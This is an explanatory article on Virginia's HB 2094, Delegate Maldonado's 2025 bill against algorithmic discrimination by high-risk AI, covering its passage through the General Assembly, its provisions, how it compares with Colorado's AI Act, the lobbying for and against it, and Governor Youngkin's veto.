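# Virginia's HB 2094: Michelle Maldonado's High-Risk AI Bill and Governor Youngkin's 2025 Veto

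## Where did HB 2094 come from, and how did it pass the General Assembly?

House Bill 2094, the High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act, was a 2025 Virginia bill on discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, housing or medical care. Delegate Michelle Lopes Maldonado, a Democrat from Manassas, sponsored it. The General Assembly passed it that February, by two votes in the Senate and six in the House. Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it on March 24. If he had signed it, Virginia would have become the second state, after Colorado, to have a broad law of this kind.

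The General Assembly has a 100-member House of Delegates and a 40-member Senate, and both must pass the same text. The 2025 session lasted about 45 days, so a bill filed in early January had to clear both chambers by late February. The governor could sign it, veto it or send it back with amendments. As the law firm Alston & Bird (2025) pointed out, it would also have become law if he did nothing by his deadline. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

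Colorado's legislature had passed its own law, SB 24-205, known as the Colorado AI Act, in 2024. It requires businesses that build high-risk AI systems to use reasonable care to protect consumers from foreseeable algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differential treatment or impact on a protected group. Businesses that use the systems have related duties. The law was originally set to take effect on February 1, 2026, but the Colorado General Assembly's *House Committee of Reference Amendment* (2025) proposed a later date. By May 2026, Colorado legislators were considering a bill to repeal and reenact the state's AI provisions, according to a fiscal note by Armstrong and Vivek (2026).

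### Maldonado, the working group and the 2024 bill

Maldonado is a former technology lawyer. Virginia DHCD's *Delegate Michelle Maldonado*, an official biography, credits her with founding the legislature's Technology & Innovation Caucus, which has members from both parties and both chambers. She also sits on the Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), a legislative body that studies technology policy and recommends bills.

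Maldonado also served on the steering committee of the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group, a bipartisan forum in which state lawmakers study AI and draft policy. In Virginia Mercury's *These bills would regulate high-risk artificial intelligence use in Virginia*, she described several years of work with lawmakers from Colorado, Connecticut and elsewhere on legislation that grew out of the group. The aim was to "minimize patchwork legislation around the nation" while Congress failed to act. If it succeeded, a company selling the same tenant-screening software in several states would face roughly the same definitions in each.

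Accounts differ on who borrowed from whom. MultiState's *Virginia Moves Legislative Framework for High-Risk AI Systems* describes HB 2094 as one of 17 bills in 10 states based on Colorado's act and Connecticut's SB 2. Pluribus News' *Q&A* with Maldonado, published while the bill was pending, says she was among the first lawmakers to file comprehensive legislation of this type, in 2024, and calls that effort a model for other states. The dates partly support both accounts. A House committee proposed a rewritten version of her 2024 bill on February 5 of that year, about three months before Colorado's legislature passed its act. HB 2094 looks more like another draft from the same group of legislators, written after one of them had gotten a version enacted, than like a copy of the Colorado law.

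The 2024 bill was HB 747. The Virginia Department of Planning and Budget's *2024 Session Fiscal Impact Statement* (2024) describes a scheme very close to the later one. Developers, the businesses that build high-risk systems, would have had to give details of them to deployers, the businesses that use them. Deployers would have had to adopt risk management policies and complete impact assessments, which are written reviews of a system's purpose, data, performance and discrimination risk. The attorney general would have enforced these requirements. HB 747 did not become law. The committee's version in the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 747* (2024) carries a "2025 session" heading, which suggests that the committee held the bill over to the next year. Maldonado started again in January 2025 with a new bill, HB 2094.

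She told the Virginia Mercury that the new legislation had more input from businesses and community organizations, a clearer enforcement role for the attorney general, and duties for distributors and integrators of AI systems as well as developers and deployers. The article applies this description to HB 2121, a companion bill that would have made developers document where their technology came from. The description fits HB 2094 at least as well, since that bill's original text has separate sections for integrators and distributors.

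Pluribus News reports that JCOTS endorsed the legislation "in concept" before the session. According to the Virginia Mercury, a state commission had also accepted recommendations to regulate AI use by both private and public entities, but the article does not make clear whether this was JCOTS or a separate Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Neither report shows that a commission approved particular wording, and the bill's wording later changed considerably.

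Maldonado's bill covered the private sector half of that program. Senator Lashrecse Aird, a Democrat from Petersburg, covered the public half with SB 1214. The Virginia Department of Planning and Budget's *State Fiscal Impact Statement* (2025) summarizes SB 1214 as a set of requirements for high-risk AI in state public bodies. A House bill with the same title failed on February 22, 2025, according to the legislative tracking service Plural (2025). The outcome of Aird's own bill is less clear.

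### Through the House

Maldonado filed HB 2094 on January 7, 2025. The Virginia Public Access Project's *HB2094* (2025), a copy of the legislature's action history, shows eight votes on the bill in less than four weeks. Plural's *HB 2094* (2025), which draws on official legislative data, gives the same figures.

| Date (2025) | Body | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| January 27 | House technology subcommittee | 6–4 |
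| January 27 | House Communications, Technology and Innovation Committee | 12–10 |
| January 31 | House Appropriations Committee | 12–10 |
| February 4 | Full House | 51–47 |
| February 12 | Senate General Laws and Technology Committee | 9–3, with 3 abstentions |
| February 14 | Senate Finance and Appropriations Committee | 9–4 |
| February 19 | Full Senate | 21–19 |
| February 20 | Full House, on the Senate's text | 52–46 |

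The Senate also voted 39–0 on February 17, but only to waive a reading required by the state constitution, so that vote doesn't show how much support the bill had.

Both chambers revised the bill through substitutes, which replace the full text. As introduced, the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 2094* (2025) would have regulated four kinds of business. For a model that scores rental applicants, the developer is the company that builds it, the deployer is the landlord who relies on it, the integrator is a software firm that builds it into a property-management product, and the distributor is a reseller. A distributor with reason to think that a system broke the rules would have had to withdraw, disable or recall it immediately.

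On January 27 the House technology committee removed distributors from the bill and made it stricter in several other places. The Virginia General Assembly's text of that date gave developers a duty of care to consumers, which the first version had placed on deployers and distributors but not developers. Deployers could still be legally presumed to have met their own duty, but now only if an independent auditor from the attorney general's list had examined the system for bias. Deployers also had to send people their decisions within three business days and publish a plain-language account of the system's logic, along with the results of the latest impact assessment.

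The same substitute made concessions to business elsewhere in the bill. The first version covered decisions about the "cost or terms" of a loan, a home or an insurance policy as well as decisions to grant or refuse one. The committee struck "cost or terms," so a lender that used AI only to set an interest rate could better argue that the bill did not cover it. The committee also exempted autonomous vehicle technology and telehealth providers. It made the exemption for banks easier to meet by no longer requiring that their regulators' rules be at least as strict as the bill's, including regular audits for discrimination.

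This text never passed either chamber. The bill went next to the Appropriations Committee, although the Virginia Department of Planning and Budget's *State Fiscal Impact Statement* (2025) on HB 2094 found that the delayed start date of July 1, 2026 made an amendment to the current two-year budget unnecessary, with funding required later. Appropriations reported a substitute on January 31. On February 3 the full House rejected the technology committee's version, adopted the Appropriations version and added amendments from Maldonado. It passed the amended bill the next day.

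### The Senate's text and the final votes

The Senate General Laws and Technology Committee took up the bill on February 12 and adopted another substitute, which dropped most of what the House technology committee had added for consumers. It removed the provisions on integrators, outside audits and published assessment results, and replaced the three-day deadline with "without undue delay". Developers were now responsible only for risks arising from "intended and contracted uses" of their systems, and they no longer had to summarize how they checked their data sources for bias.

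For individual applicants, the largest change was to their rights after a refusal. Under the January 27 text, anyone who received an adverse decision could get the reasons, correct wrong data and appeal. The February 12 text kept those rights only where the decision rested on personal data beyond what the person had given the deployer directly. A tenant rejected solely on the basis of the application form, rather than a purchased credit file, would not have had them. Some of these cuts may have come from the Appropriations substitute or Maldonado's floor amendments rather than the Senate committee. The February 12 text also kept the developers' duty of care and an instruction to courts to read consumer protections broadly and exemptions narrowly.

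Maldonado presented the result as a compromise. At the February 12 hearing, she told senators that she had spent more than a year on the bill with dozens of interested parties, Andrews reports in *Virginia Legislature passes AI bill, but unclear if governor will sign it*, an article for the privacy professionals' association IAPP. She said each of them "got something out of this bill" but had also failed to get something into it. Representatives of Verizon and the Broadband Association of Virginia told the committee that they supported the amended version.

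Some of the bill's limits, though, predate the late bargaining. From the first text onward, a system counted as high-risk only if its makers specifically intended it to make a consequential decision (one with a serious effect on access to housing, credit, work and similar goods) or to be a "substantial factor" in one. A substantial factor had to be the "principal basis" of the decision, which meant that someone used the system's output without human review or without meaningful human consideration. The law firm WilmerHale's *Comprehensive AI Bill Poised for Governor’s Signature in Virginia* singles out this test as a reason the bill was potentially narrower than Colorado's act, under which a system need only assist in the decision. The January 7 text also contained the exemption for insurers and the ban on private lawsuits. Maldonado had been negotiating with industry, civil society and labor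 groups for months by then, so these may have been concessions she made before the session opened.

The full Senate passed the substitute 21–19 on February 19, and the House completed passage by accepting it 52–46 on February 20. Andrews dates the Senate vote to February 20 and gives the final House vote as 51–47, which was the House count on February 4.

The votes split almost entirely along party lines. FastDemocracy's *High-risk artificial intelligence; definitions, development, deployment, and use, civil penalties* (2025) lists the roll calls by name but without party labels. Democrats held the House 51–49 and the Senate 21–19 at the time. On February 4, all 51 House Democrats voted yes, 47 Republicans voted no, and two Republicans did not vote. The Senate split exactly by party. When the House voted again on February 20, one Republican, N. Baxter Ennis, switched from no to yes, and no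 one else changed sides. The amendments may have softened opposition among businesses, but they won over only one Republican in the two chambers' floor votes.

With every member present, overriding a veto would have taken 67 votes in the House and 27 in the Senate, 15 and 6 more than the bill had received. The final text, the Virginia General Assembly's *High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act* (2025), kept the terms of the February 12 draft and reached Youngkin on March 11. He had until 11:59 p.m. on March 24 to act and had taken no public position on the bill. Maldonado had told colleagues in February that she was open to more changes, so Youngkin could plausibly have returned the bill with amendments. He vetoed it on the deadline day, and the House sustained the veto on April 2.

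## What would the bill have required?

Under the Virginia General Assembly's final text of HB 2094, a business would have had duties only if its AI system met a series of definitions. These definitions did not cover every system used in hiring or lending, and real human involvement in a decision could have been enough to exclude a system.

### Which systems the bill covered

The bill defined a consequential decision as one with a "material legal, or similarly significant, effect" on whether a consumer received any of nine things: release from incarceration or court supervision (including parole, probation and pardons), education, access to employment, financial or lending services, access to health care, housing, insurance, marital status or legal services.

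Decisions about parole and marital status were an odd thing to include in a private-sector bill. The bill's definition of "person" excluded government bodies, so neither a parole board nor a court could have been a deployer. A company that sold software only to parole boards probably would not have been a developer either, since developers were businesses that supplied deployers or consumers. At most, the bill's parole coverage would have applied to private contractors with some say over release.

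The software also had to use machine learning, which the bill defined as building statistical models from data. A scoring formula written by hand would not have counted, even if it rejected people automatically. *After the Virginia AI Bill Was Vetoed*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the definition as broad enough to cover decades-old technology, including programs built on simple heuristics. That is plausible for basic statistical prediction, but a program that only applies fixed rules would not seem to meet the machine learning requirement.

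An AI system was high-risk only if it was "specifically intended" to make a consequential decision on its own or be a substantial factor in one. The definition did not specify whose intention counted. The nonprofit Consumer Reports (2025) took it to be the developer's when it wrote to senators about an earlier version with the same wording. It warned that a vendor could avoid the law by marketing its tool as "assisting" in decisions.

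An AI output was a substantial factor if it could change the outcome and served as the principal basis of the decision. Whether it was the principal basis depended on how people used it. For example, a system might be designed to give a credit score to a loan officer who reads the file, weighs the score against other evidence and sometimes overrules it. The score might change many decisions, but it would not be their principal basis, so the system would not be high-risk.

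It is less clear whether the bill would have covered rubber-stamping. An output was the principal basis for a decision if someone used it without human review or involvement "or" meaningful human consideration. Suppose a clerk clicks "confirm" on every rejection without opening the file. If both things must be missing, as in "without milk or sugar," the bill would not have applied, because the click is a form of human involvement. If it is enough for either one to be missing, the bill would have applied, because the clerk gave the output no meaningful consideration. Courts usually try to avoid making any phrase in a statute redundant, but each reading makes one of these two phrases redundant. The bill's instruction to read consumer protections broadly favors the second reading.

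Companies would have decided for themselves, at least at first, whether the bill covered them. Consumer Reports objected that a company that decided it was not covered would make no disclosures, which would leave an enforcer with little information. Its letter cites Cornell University researchers who studied a New York City hiring law with a similar definition. They found extremely low compliance and attributed it partly to the definition.

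Under the bill, a system was not high-risk, whatever the type of decision, if its purpose was to perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of a completed human activity, detect patterns in decisions or departures from those patterns, or prepare for an assessment relevant to a consequential decision. CSIS traces this list to the European Union's AI Act. The exclusion for preparatory tasks could have mattered most for screening software, because a vendor can describe almost any score as preparation for someone else's assessment.

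The bill also excluded 19 technologies by name. Most were basic computing tools: databases, data storage, networking, firewalls, cybersecurity, anti-malware and anti-virus software, spam and robocall filters, domain registration, website loading, web caching and web hosting. The list also included calculators, spreadsheets, spell-checkers, AI-enabled video games, autonomous vehicles, and anti-fraud tools that don't use facial recognition. The last entry was chatbots that give information or recommendations, provided that an acceptable use policy banned discriminatory or unlawful content.

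### Job applicants and employees

The bill covered decisions about "access to employment," but it protected only consumers, and its definition of a consumer excluded anyone acting "in a commercial or employment context." WilmerHale reads the exclusion as an exemption for employers that use AI. Ogletree Deakins, an employment law firm, reads it more narrowly. It argues that job applicants are still consumers because they act for their own reasons and not on behalf of a business, but that they probably stop being consumers once hired.

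Ogletree Deakins has the better argument. If applicants were not consumers, the words "access to employment" would protect almost nobody. Law360's *Virginia AI Bills Could Serve As Nationwide Model* traces the exclusion to Virginia's privacy law, the Consumer Data Protection Act. That law has a separate exemption for data about job applicants (Code of Virginia, *Scope; exemptions*), and HB 2094 borrowed the definition without it. The omission is only modest evidence that applicants count as consumers, because the same exemption also names current employees, whom the definition already excludes.

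Existing employees would therefore have had little protection when an employer used AI to monitor them or judge their performance. For that reason, the privacy group EPIC (2025) asked senators to delete the exclusion.

### What developers and deployers owed

Developers and deployers would have had to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The protected traits included age, disability, race, religion, sex, sexual orientation, reproductive health and limited English proficiency. The bill did not treat testing one's own system for bias or widening an applicant pool to increase diversity as discrimination. A lender whose system discriminated despite reasonable care would not have breached this duty, but could still have been liable under existing civil rights law.

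Before supplying a high-risk system, a developer would have had to give the buyer documents describing the system's intended uses and outputs, known limitations and discrimination risks. The documents also had to explain how the developer had tested the system and reduced those risks, how to use and monitor it, and enough else for the buyer to complete an impact assessment. The developer would have had 90 days to update them after a substantial modification. A company that built a system only for its own use would not have had to write them, but would still have had a deployer's duties.

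Developers of high-risk generative systems would also have had to mark synthetic content, such as AI-made images, audio and video, so that consumers could detect it with standard tools. This rule would have missed most deepfakes, which Ogletree Deakins suggests were its target, because an ordinary image generator is not intended to decide who gets a loan or a job and so would not have been high-risk. An AI video interviewer that also scored candidates might have been high-risk. The bill exempted text-only content, content unlikely to mislead a reasonable person and tools for standard editing. The marking could not interfere with artistic or satirical works.

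The bill would have required more of deployers. Before using a high-risk system for a consequential decision, a deployer had to adopt a risk management policy that set out who would look for discrimination risks and how. It also had to complete an impact assessment that included the steps taken against any discrimination risks. A significant update to the system required a new assessment. One assessment could cover several comparable systems, and a similar assessment done under another law would also count. The deployer had to keep the records for at least three years after it stopped using the system. It also had to make available a statement on how it managed discrimination risk.

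The notice to individuals would have had to explain in plain language which personal characteristics the system measured, how it measured them, why they mattered to the decision and what part humans played. But the deployer would have owed this notice only when it used the system "to interact with a consumer." Consumer Reports pointed out that a rental applicant usually deals with the landlord and never uses the screening software. Many people scored by the software might therefore have received no notice.

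If a decision based on personal data from outside sources went against someone, the bill would have given them the right to know the reasons, correct the data and appeal. The Senate kept these rights when it cut other parts of the bill. The deployer would have had to explain how much the system contributed to the decision and where its data came from. Appeals would have had to allow human review if that was "technically reasonable and practicable." A deployer could have refused an appeal that was not in the person's best interest, for instance because delay would endanger someone's life.

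The bill granted the right to correct data "pursuant to" the Consumer Data Protection Act, which left the right's scope uncertain. Under the Code of Virginia, that law covers only businesses that handle the personal data of at least 100,000 consumers a year, or of 25,000 if they earn more than half their revenue from selling such data. It also exempts information in credit and similar background reports to the extent that the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act regulates its use. If a court had applied these limits to HB 2094, many small deployers would not have had to correct data. A court might instead have read the phrase as a reference to the privacy law's procedures, without limiting who had to follow them.

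### Recognized standards and exemptions

A business could have gained some legal protection by following a recognized standard. The bill named two: the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency, and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. A system that conformed to either of these, or to another recognized framework, would be presumed to meet the bill's "related requirements." A business that met the requirements would also be presumed to have used reasonable care, though the attorney general could rebut that second presumption.

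The scope of "related requirements" is unclear. The phrase reasonably fits the risk management policy and the impact assessment, but it would be hard to argue that a company's use of the NIST framework showed that it had sent a rejected applicant the reasons for its decision.

Several regulated industries had conditional exemptions:

- Banks, credit unions, mortgage lenders and their service providers counted as compliant if they were subject to a regulator's published guidance or rules on high-risk AI.
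- Insurers were exempt if the State Corporation Commission, Virginia's insurance regulator, or a comparable federal body supervised them. The regulator also had to be able to examine them under rules on unfair discrimination or suitable guidance on AI.
- Health care organizations subject to HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, were exempt when a health care provider had to act on the AI's recommendation, and for administrative and similar internal uses. The exemption for telehealth providers appears to have had no such conditions.
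- Systems that a federal agency had approved or cleared were exempt, as were systems that met federal standards at least as strict as the bill.

A business that relied on an exemption would have had to prove that it qualified. The exemptions would still have excluded much of what the nine areas seemed to cover, especially in insurance. The bill had no exemption specifically for small businesses, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) complained.

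The bill also exempted a long list of ordinary activities. These included internal operations "reasonably aligned with the expectations of the consumer," which CSIS considers a possible loophole. The exemption for steps that a consumer requests before entering a contract could be just as broad, since processing a loan or rental application is such a step. The bill required exemptions to be read narrowly, which would have helped the attorney general argue against that reading.

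### Enforcement and penalties

Only the attorney general would have had the power to enforce the bill, by demanding documents, asking a court to stop a violation and seeking civil penalties. Individuals could not sue under the bill, but they kept their existing rights to sue under other laws. The penalty was up to $1,000 for an ordinary violation and $1,000 to $10,000 for a willful one, plus attorney fees and costs. Each violation counted separately.

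Some summaries, such as Faegre Drinker's *Virginia Legislature Passes High-Risk AI Regulation Bill* (2025), give the $10,000 maximum for willful violations but leave out the minimum. For comparison, violations of the state's privacy law can cost up to $7,500 each, according to the Virginia Attorney General's *The Virginia Consumer Data Protection Act*.

A business that discovered its own violation would have had a defense if it fixed the problem within 45 days, notified the attorney general, showed that it had mitigated any harm and otherwise complied with the bill. Before suing, the attorney general would have had to consult the business about whether it could fix the violation. The attorney general could then choose whether to allow 45 days for the fix, based on factors such as the number of violations, the size of the business and the likelihood of injury to the public. These provisions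 would have taken effect on July 1, 2026.

### A tenant-screening example

Suppose a vendor sells landlords a machine-learning system that scores applicants using their application forms, purchased credit files and other outside records. The vendor markets it for automatic decisions, and a landlord sets it to reject everyone below a cutoff. Because no one reviews the rejections, the score is the principal basis of a housing decision, and the system would have been high-risk under the bill.

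The vendor would have had to take reasonable care to guard against discrimination risks and give the landlord the required documents. The landlord would have needed a risk management policy and an impact assessment before the first rejection, and would have had to make available a statement on how it manages risk. It would also have had to notify rejected applicants promptly and, because the score used outside data, give them reasons and a chance to appeal. A right to correct the credit file is less certain, since the privacy law's size thresholds and its exemption for credit reports could each have prevented it. Advance notice might have depended on whether applicants typed their details into the vendor's own web form.

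HB 2094 also used the term "personal data" without defining it. The Virginia Attorney General's summary of the privacy law excludes public government records from that term. If a court had read HB 2094 the same way, an applicant whom the system rejected because of a court eviction record might not have been entitled even to an explanation.

If the vendor instead designed and sold the score as an aid for leasing staff, who read every application and sometimes overruled the score, it would no longer be the principal basis for the decision, and neither company would have duties under the bill. Mixed cases are less clear. If a landlord added careful review to a product sold for automatic rejection, the system could still count as high-risk because of its intended purpose. If a landlord switched off the review that a vendor had intended, the vendor might have no duties, and the landlord's duties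 could depend on whose intention counted.

Suppose the landlord in the automatic version knowingly withheld reasons from 50 rejected applicants, and a court counted one willful violation for each. The penalties would total $50,000 to $500,000, plus fees and costs. If the 50 violations were not willful, the penalties could not exceed $50,000. The bill did not define what made up a single violation, so a court might count them differently.

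### How the bill compared with Colorado's law

The Colorado AI Act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), shares much of HB 2094's structure and wording, but it would have covered both main versions of the tenant-screening example. The Colorado act covers a score that only assists staff if the score can change the outcome. The table compares the bill with the act as passed in 2024.

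| Provision | HB 2094 | Colorado AI Act as passed |
|---|---|---|
| AI's role in the decision | Principal basis | Assists in the decision and can alter it |
| What makes a system high-risk | Its specifically intended purpose | What it does when deployed |
| People protected | Residents acting in an individual or household context | All residents |
| Decisions covered | Provision or denial, in nine areas | Provision, denial, cost or terms, in eight areas |
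| Advance notice | When the system interacts with a consumer | Before any covered decision |
| Reasons and appeal | Adverse decisions based on outside personal data | All adverse decisions |
| Impact assessment | Before first use and significant updates | At least yearly, and within 90 days of a substantial modification |
| Reporting discrimination to the attorney general | No routine duty | Within 90 days of discovery |
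| Deployers with under 50 employees | No exemption | Conditional relief from several duties |
| Penalty | Up to $1,000, or $1,000–$10,000 if willful | Deceptive trade practice, with no dollar figure in the act |
| Fixing violations | Defense for self-discovered violations, plus an optional 45-day notice period | Defense for self-discovered violations, with no notice period |
| Start date | July 1, 2026 | February 1, 2026 |

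Colorado's act excludes a nearly identical list of technologies, but not when one of them makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in making one. It would therefore cover an anti-fraud tool that automatically rejected rental applicants as suspected impostors. HB 2094 would have excluded that tool unless it used facial recognition.

Virginia's bill was broader than Colorado's act on some points. It included a duty to mark synthetic content, which Colorado's act lacks, though Colorado does require businesses to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system, unless that is obvious. Colorado also exempts small deployers from the risk policy and impact assessment if they use a system as intended, don't train it on their own data and pass on the developer's assessment. A landlord with ten employees and an automatic screening tool could therefore have faced more paperwork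 in Virginia than in Colorado.

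## Who lobbied over the bill, and why did Youngkin veto it?

HB 2094 was narrower than Colorado's law, but its main business opponents still objected, and consumer groups that shared its aims turned against it because of its limits. By late February 2025, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was asking Youngkin to veto the bill because it considered it too burdensome, while EPIC was criticizing it as too weak.

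### Objections from business

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce first objected in a letter to the House subcommittee that took the first vote, *HB 2094 US Chamber 1 27 24* (2025). Jordan Crenshaw, a senior vice president, called Maldonado's goal "laudable" but asked members not to pass the bill as drafted. He wanted legislators to work out which harms Virginia law already covered, then write rules only for the gaps. He also warned of a patchwork of state laws and wanted small businesses that acted in good faith to have more protection from liability.

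Crenshaw was asking for a veto by February 19, a day before the House gave its final approval. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *House Bill 2094* (2025), he told Youngkin that the General Assembly had still not done this analysis and that the bill did not fit with the Virginia Human Rights Act, the state's antidiscrimination law. He also cited a Chamber finding that 98% of small businesses use tools that are in some way AI-enabled. That figure is a poor guide to how many businesses the bill would have affected, because the bill explicitly excluded spreadsheets, spell-checkers and spam filters, and few other everyday tools decide who gets a loan or a job.

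The Chamber of Progress, a separate group, is a technology industry coalition that describes itself as center-left. Its chief executive, Adam Kovacevich, formerly led public policy at Google. In *Virginia leads the country in tech talent* (2025), a Cardinal News opinion piece, he warned that the bill could turn Virginia "from an AI hub into a ghost town" and that startups would feel the cost more than Google or Nvidia. He wanted the state to strengthen its existing civil rights laws instead, so that the same rules applied whether or not a decision involved software. His colleague Brianna January, whom Andrews quotes, said it is often hard to tell whether discrimination comes from a system's training data or from the person who approves its output. HB 2094 would have avoided many of those cases because it generally did not apply when a person gave the output meaningful thought.

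Two free-market groups also wrote to the governor. In the R Street Institute's *Letter to Virginia Governor Glenn Youngkin in Opposition to VA HB 2094* (2025), Adam Thierer and Robert Melvin argued that the bill copied a failed European model, conflicted with the Trump administration's AI policy and could invite frivolous lawsuits. The claim about lawsuits is hard to reconcile with the bill, which gave individuals no right to sue. The European comparison is also weak. CSIS found that the bill borrowed several definitions and concepts from the EU's AI Act but few of its obligations. Fines for breaking the EU's high-risk rules can reach €15 million, while the Virginia bill capped fines at $10,000 per violation.

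ALEC Action's *Opposition to Virginia HB2094 (2025)* argued more broadly that the bill's definitions could cover nearly all modern software that uses machine learning or algorithms. The bill defined AI systems broadly, but its duties applied only to high-risk systems. ALEC Action preferred a program like Utah's, in which the state studies possible AI rules and startups can test products under agreements that relax existing rules.

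### Objections from consumer groups

Consumer Reports and EPIC told senators they opposed the bill unless the Senate amended it. They objected to the loopholes in its definitions and to its basic approach. Civil rights laws prohibit discrimination outright, whereas HB 2094 would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent it, with a presumption that they had done so if they completed the steps it set out.

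In her February 11 letter for Consumer Reports, *House Bill 2094* (2025), policy analyst Grace Gedye explained how this could backfire. An employer with a biased hiring tool might comply with the AI law while violating employment law, which would make a simple discrimination case harder to argue and more confusing for a jury. She also feared that courts might apply the weaker standard to older civil rights statutes. Gedye wanted the bill to ban discriminatory systems and require developers to test for disparate impact, meaning worse results for a protected group even without intent to discriminate. She also asked senators to remove provisions that let companies fix violations before facing a penalty and withhold trade secrets from the attorney general, the bill's only enforcer.

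Five days later, EPIC's *H.B. 2094, Virginia High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act* (2025), a letter cosigned by the Consumer Federation of America, made many of the same requests and added one for a right for individuals to sue. The Senate passed the bill on February 19 without these changes. EPIC's *Virginia Legislature Passes Weak AI Bill Full of Loopholes* (2025) followed two days later. Most of its criticisms match the bill's text, but EPIC overstated its case in writing that the bill restricted people's rights to sue over AI discrimination, because their existing rights would have stayed in place.

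After the veto, law fellow Kara Williams said in EPIC's *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025) that EPIC "was pleased to see it vetoed." Gedye said in Pluribus News' *Youngkin AI veto signals growing anti-regulation push* (2025) that Consumer Reports appreciated the bill's intent. But she said it would have let many companies evade the law, and that legislators should aim higher.

### Support for the bill

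Among advocacy groups, the Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, supported the bill most clearly. Its policy analyst Adam Cappio, whom Andrews also quoted, argued that companies would know what they had to do to comply because the bill named the NIST and ISO standards. He thought the bill might put too much of the work on deployers and too little on developers, but considered the deployers' duties reasonable in practice.

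Verizon and the Broadband Association of Virginia supported the amended version, so business was not united against the bill. However, neither is known mainly for making hiring, lending or tenant-screening software, and Andrews does not report why they supported it.

### The veto message

Youngkin explained his decision in a message of about 300 words, the Governor of Virginia's *Governor's Veto* (2025). He objected that the bill would hurt the economy, duplicate existing protections, fit poorly with a fast-changing industry and burden small companies most. He also pointed to his own executive order on AI, and did not address the consumer groups' complaints.

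Youngkin wrote that his administration had met its goal of helping launch 10,000 startups and had added thousands of technology jobs. He predicted that HB 2094 would undermine this progress by discouraging job creation and investment, but he did not estimate the loss.

The bill gave companies less reason to avoid Virginia than this suggests. Under the General Assembly's final text, a developer's duties depended on whether it did business in Virginia and supplied a high-risk system there. A Texas company that sold a tenant-screening model to a Richmond landlord would have had the same duties as a Virginia company, while a Virginia company would have had none if it sold only to Texans. A company that kept its Virginia customers would not have avoided these duties by moving its engineers out of the state. The bill would also have put few burdens on the state's data centers, which Kovacevich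 listed among its strengths in AI, because running a data center does not involve building or using a high-risk system.

Youngkin's warning about the availability of new technology is more plausible. Some vendors might have chosen not to sell in Virginia because of the paperwork, and some small landlords might have given up automated screening. Losing the software would have hurt those landlords, but not necessarily applicants if it was biased.

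Maldonado had answered the innovation argument before the veto, in her Pluribus News interview. She said the bill would have companies check their systems before release, as part of the quality assurance that technology firms already do, and would not dictate whether anyone could use AI. That fairly describes much of what developers would have had to do, but it understates the work for deployers, some of whom would also have had to explain decisions and handle appeals.

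Youngkin also argued that existing laws already dealt with discrimination, privacy, data use and libel. HB 2094 had little to do with libel, but he had a point about discrimination, because the bill defined algorithmic discrimination as *unlawful* treatment or impact and so mostly targeted results that other laws already prohibited. Ogletree Deakins agrees that a company whose AI tool makes biased hiring decisions could still be liable under those laws.

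The bill would have added duties that apply before anyone sues. Ogletree Deakins notes that, without it, Virginia law does not explicitly require impact assessments, the new disclosures or risk management programs for AI. For an applicant, the disclosures could matter as much as the prohibition. Someone who doesn't know that software scored them, or what data it used, will struggle to show that the score was discriminatory. Consumer Reports made this argument in its letter, though it opposed the bill.

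Maldonado rejected the choice between new rules and existing law, telling Pluribus News, "I think it's both-and." She said that hiring software had already removed women and people of color from lists of candidates, and that social media had shown the harm in waiting until after a technology's release to correct it. Her reasons justify checking systems before they are used, but they don't address the Chamber's complaint that nobody had worked out where Virginia law fell short. Youngkin didn't provide that analysis in his veto message either.

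Youngkin's description of the framework as "rigid" is only partly accurate. The bill let companies rely on the latest version of the NIST or ISO standard, so their route to compliance could change without new legislation. The attorney general could also have designated other frameworks for deployers' risk policies. What counts as reasonable care can change as testing methods improve. If a system kept learning after its release, the resulting changes did not count as substantial modifications as long as the deployer had planned for them in its first impact assessment.

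Other parts would have been harder to update. The nine types of decision and the 19 excluded technologies were written into the bill, and its enforcement section gave the attorney general no express power to revise them. A deployer would also have needed a new impact assessment before using a "significant update," which the bill did not define. Kovacevich exaggerated the problem when he wrote that each model update would bring additional costs, but a company whose model changed every month might have had to keep deciding whether an update was significant.

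The burden on small firms was Youngkin's best-supported objection. Unlike Virginia's privacy law and Colorado's AI act, the bill had no threshold that spared smaller companies. A company's size mattered only when the attorney general decided whether to give it time to fix a violation.

CSIS, which otherwise considered the bill friendly to industry, shared part of this concern. It counted three main obligations for deployers and two for developers, and pointed out that deployers are usually smaller and know less about AI. It gave the example of a public school trying to follow the 50-page ISO standard. The bill did not count government bodies such as public schools as deployers, but a small private college that used AI to reject applicants could have faced a similar task. Many other small businesses would have had no duties under the bill, because they did not use AI for consequential decisions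 or because a person gave its output real consideration.

A size threshold would have been a natural amendment, and Maldonado had said she was open to changes. According to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Governor's Amendments and Vetoes* (2025), Youngkin vetoed 157 bills from the session and proposed amendments to 160, including HB 1642, which barred officials from basing criminal justice decisions, such as sentencing or parole, solely on an AI tool's recommendation. On the day he vetoed HB 2094, he signed another of Maldonado's AI bills, HB 2124, which the Transparency Coalition's *Virginia Gov. Youngkin signs one AI bill, vetoes another* (2025) describes as an extension of defamation law to AI-generated content. Youngkin did not explain in his veto message why he rejected HB 2094 instead of proposing amendments.

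Finally, Youngkin cited Executive Order 30 as evidence that he supported responsible AI governance. Quinlan reports in *Virginia governor vetoes AI discrimination bill that would have protected consumers* that Youngkin signed the order in January 2024. Ogletree Deakins explains that it directed the state's information technology agency to write AI standards for executive branch agencies, which the agency published that June, and created a task force to recommend further safeguards. Vendors that supply AI to executive branch agencies must also meet the standards.

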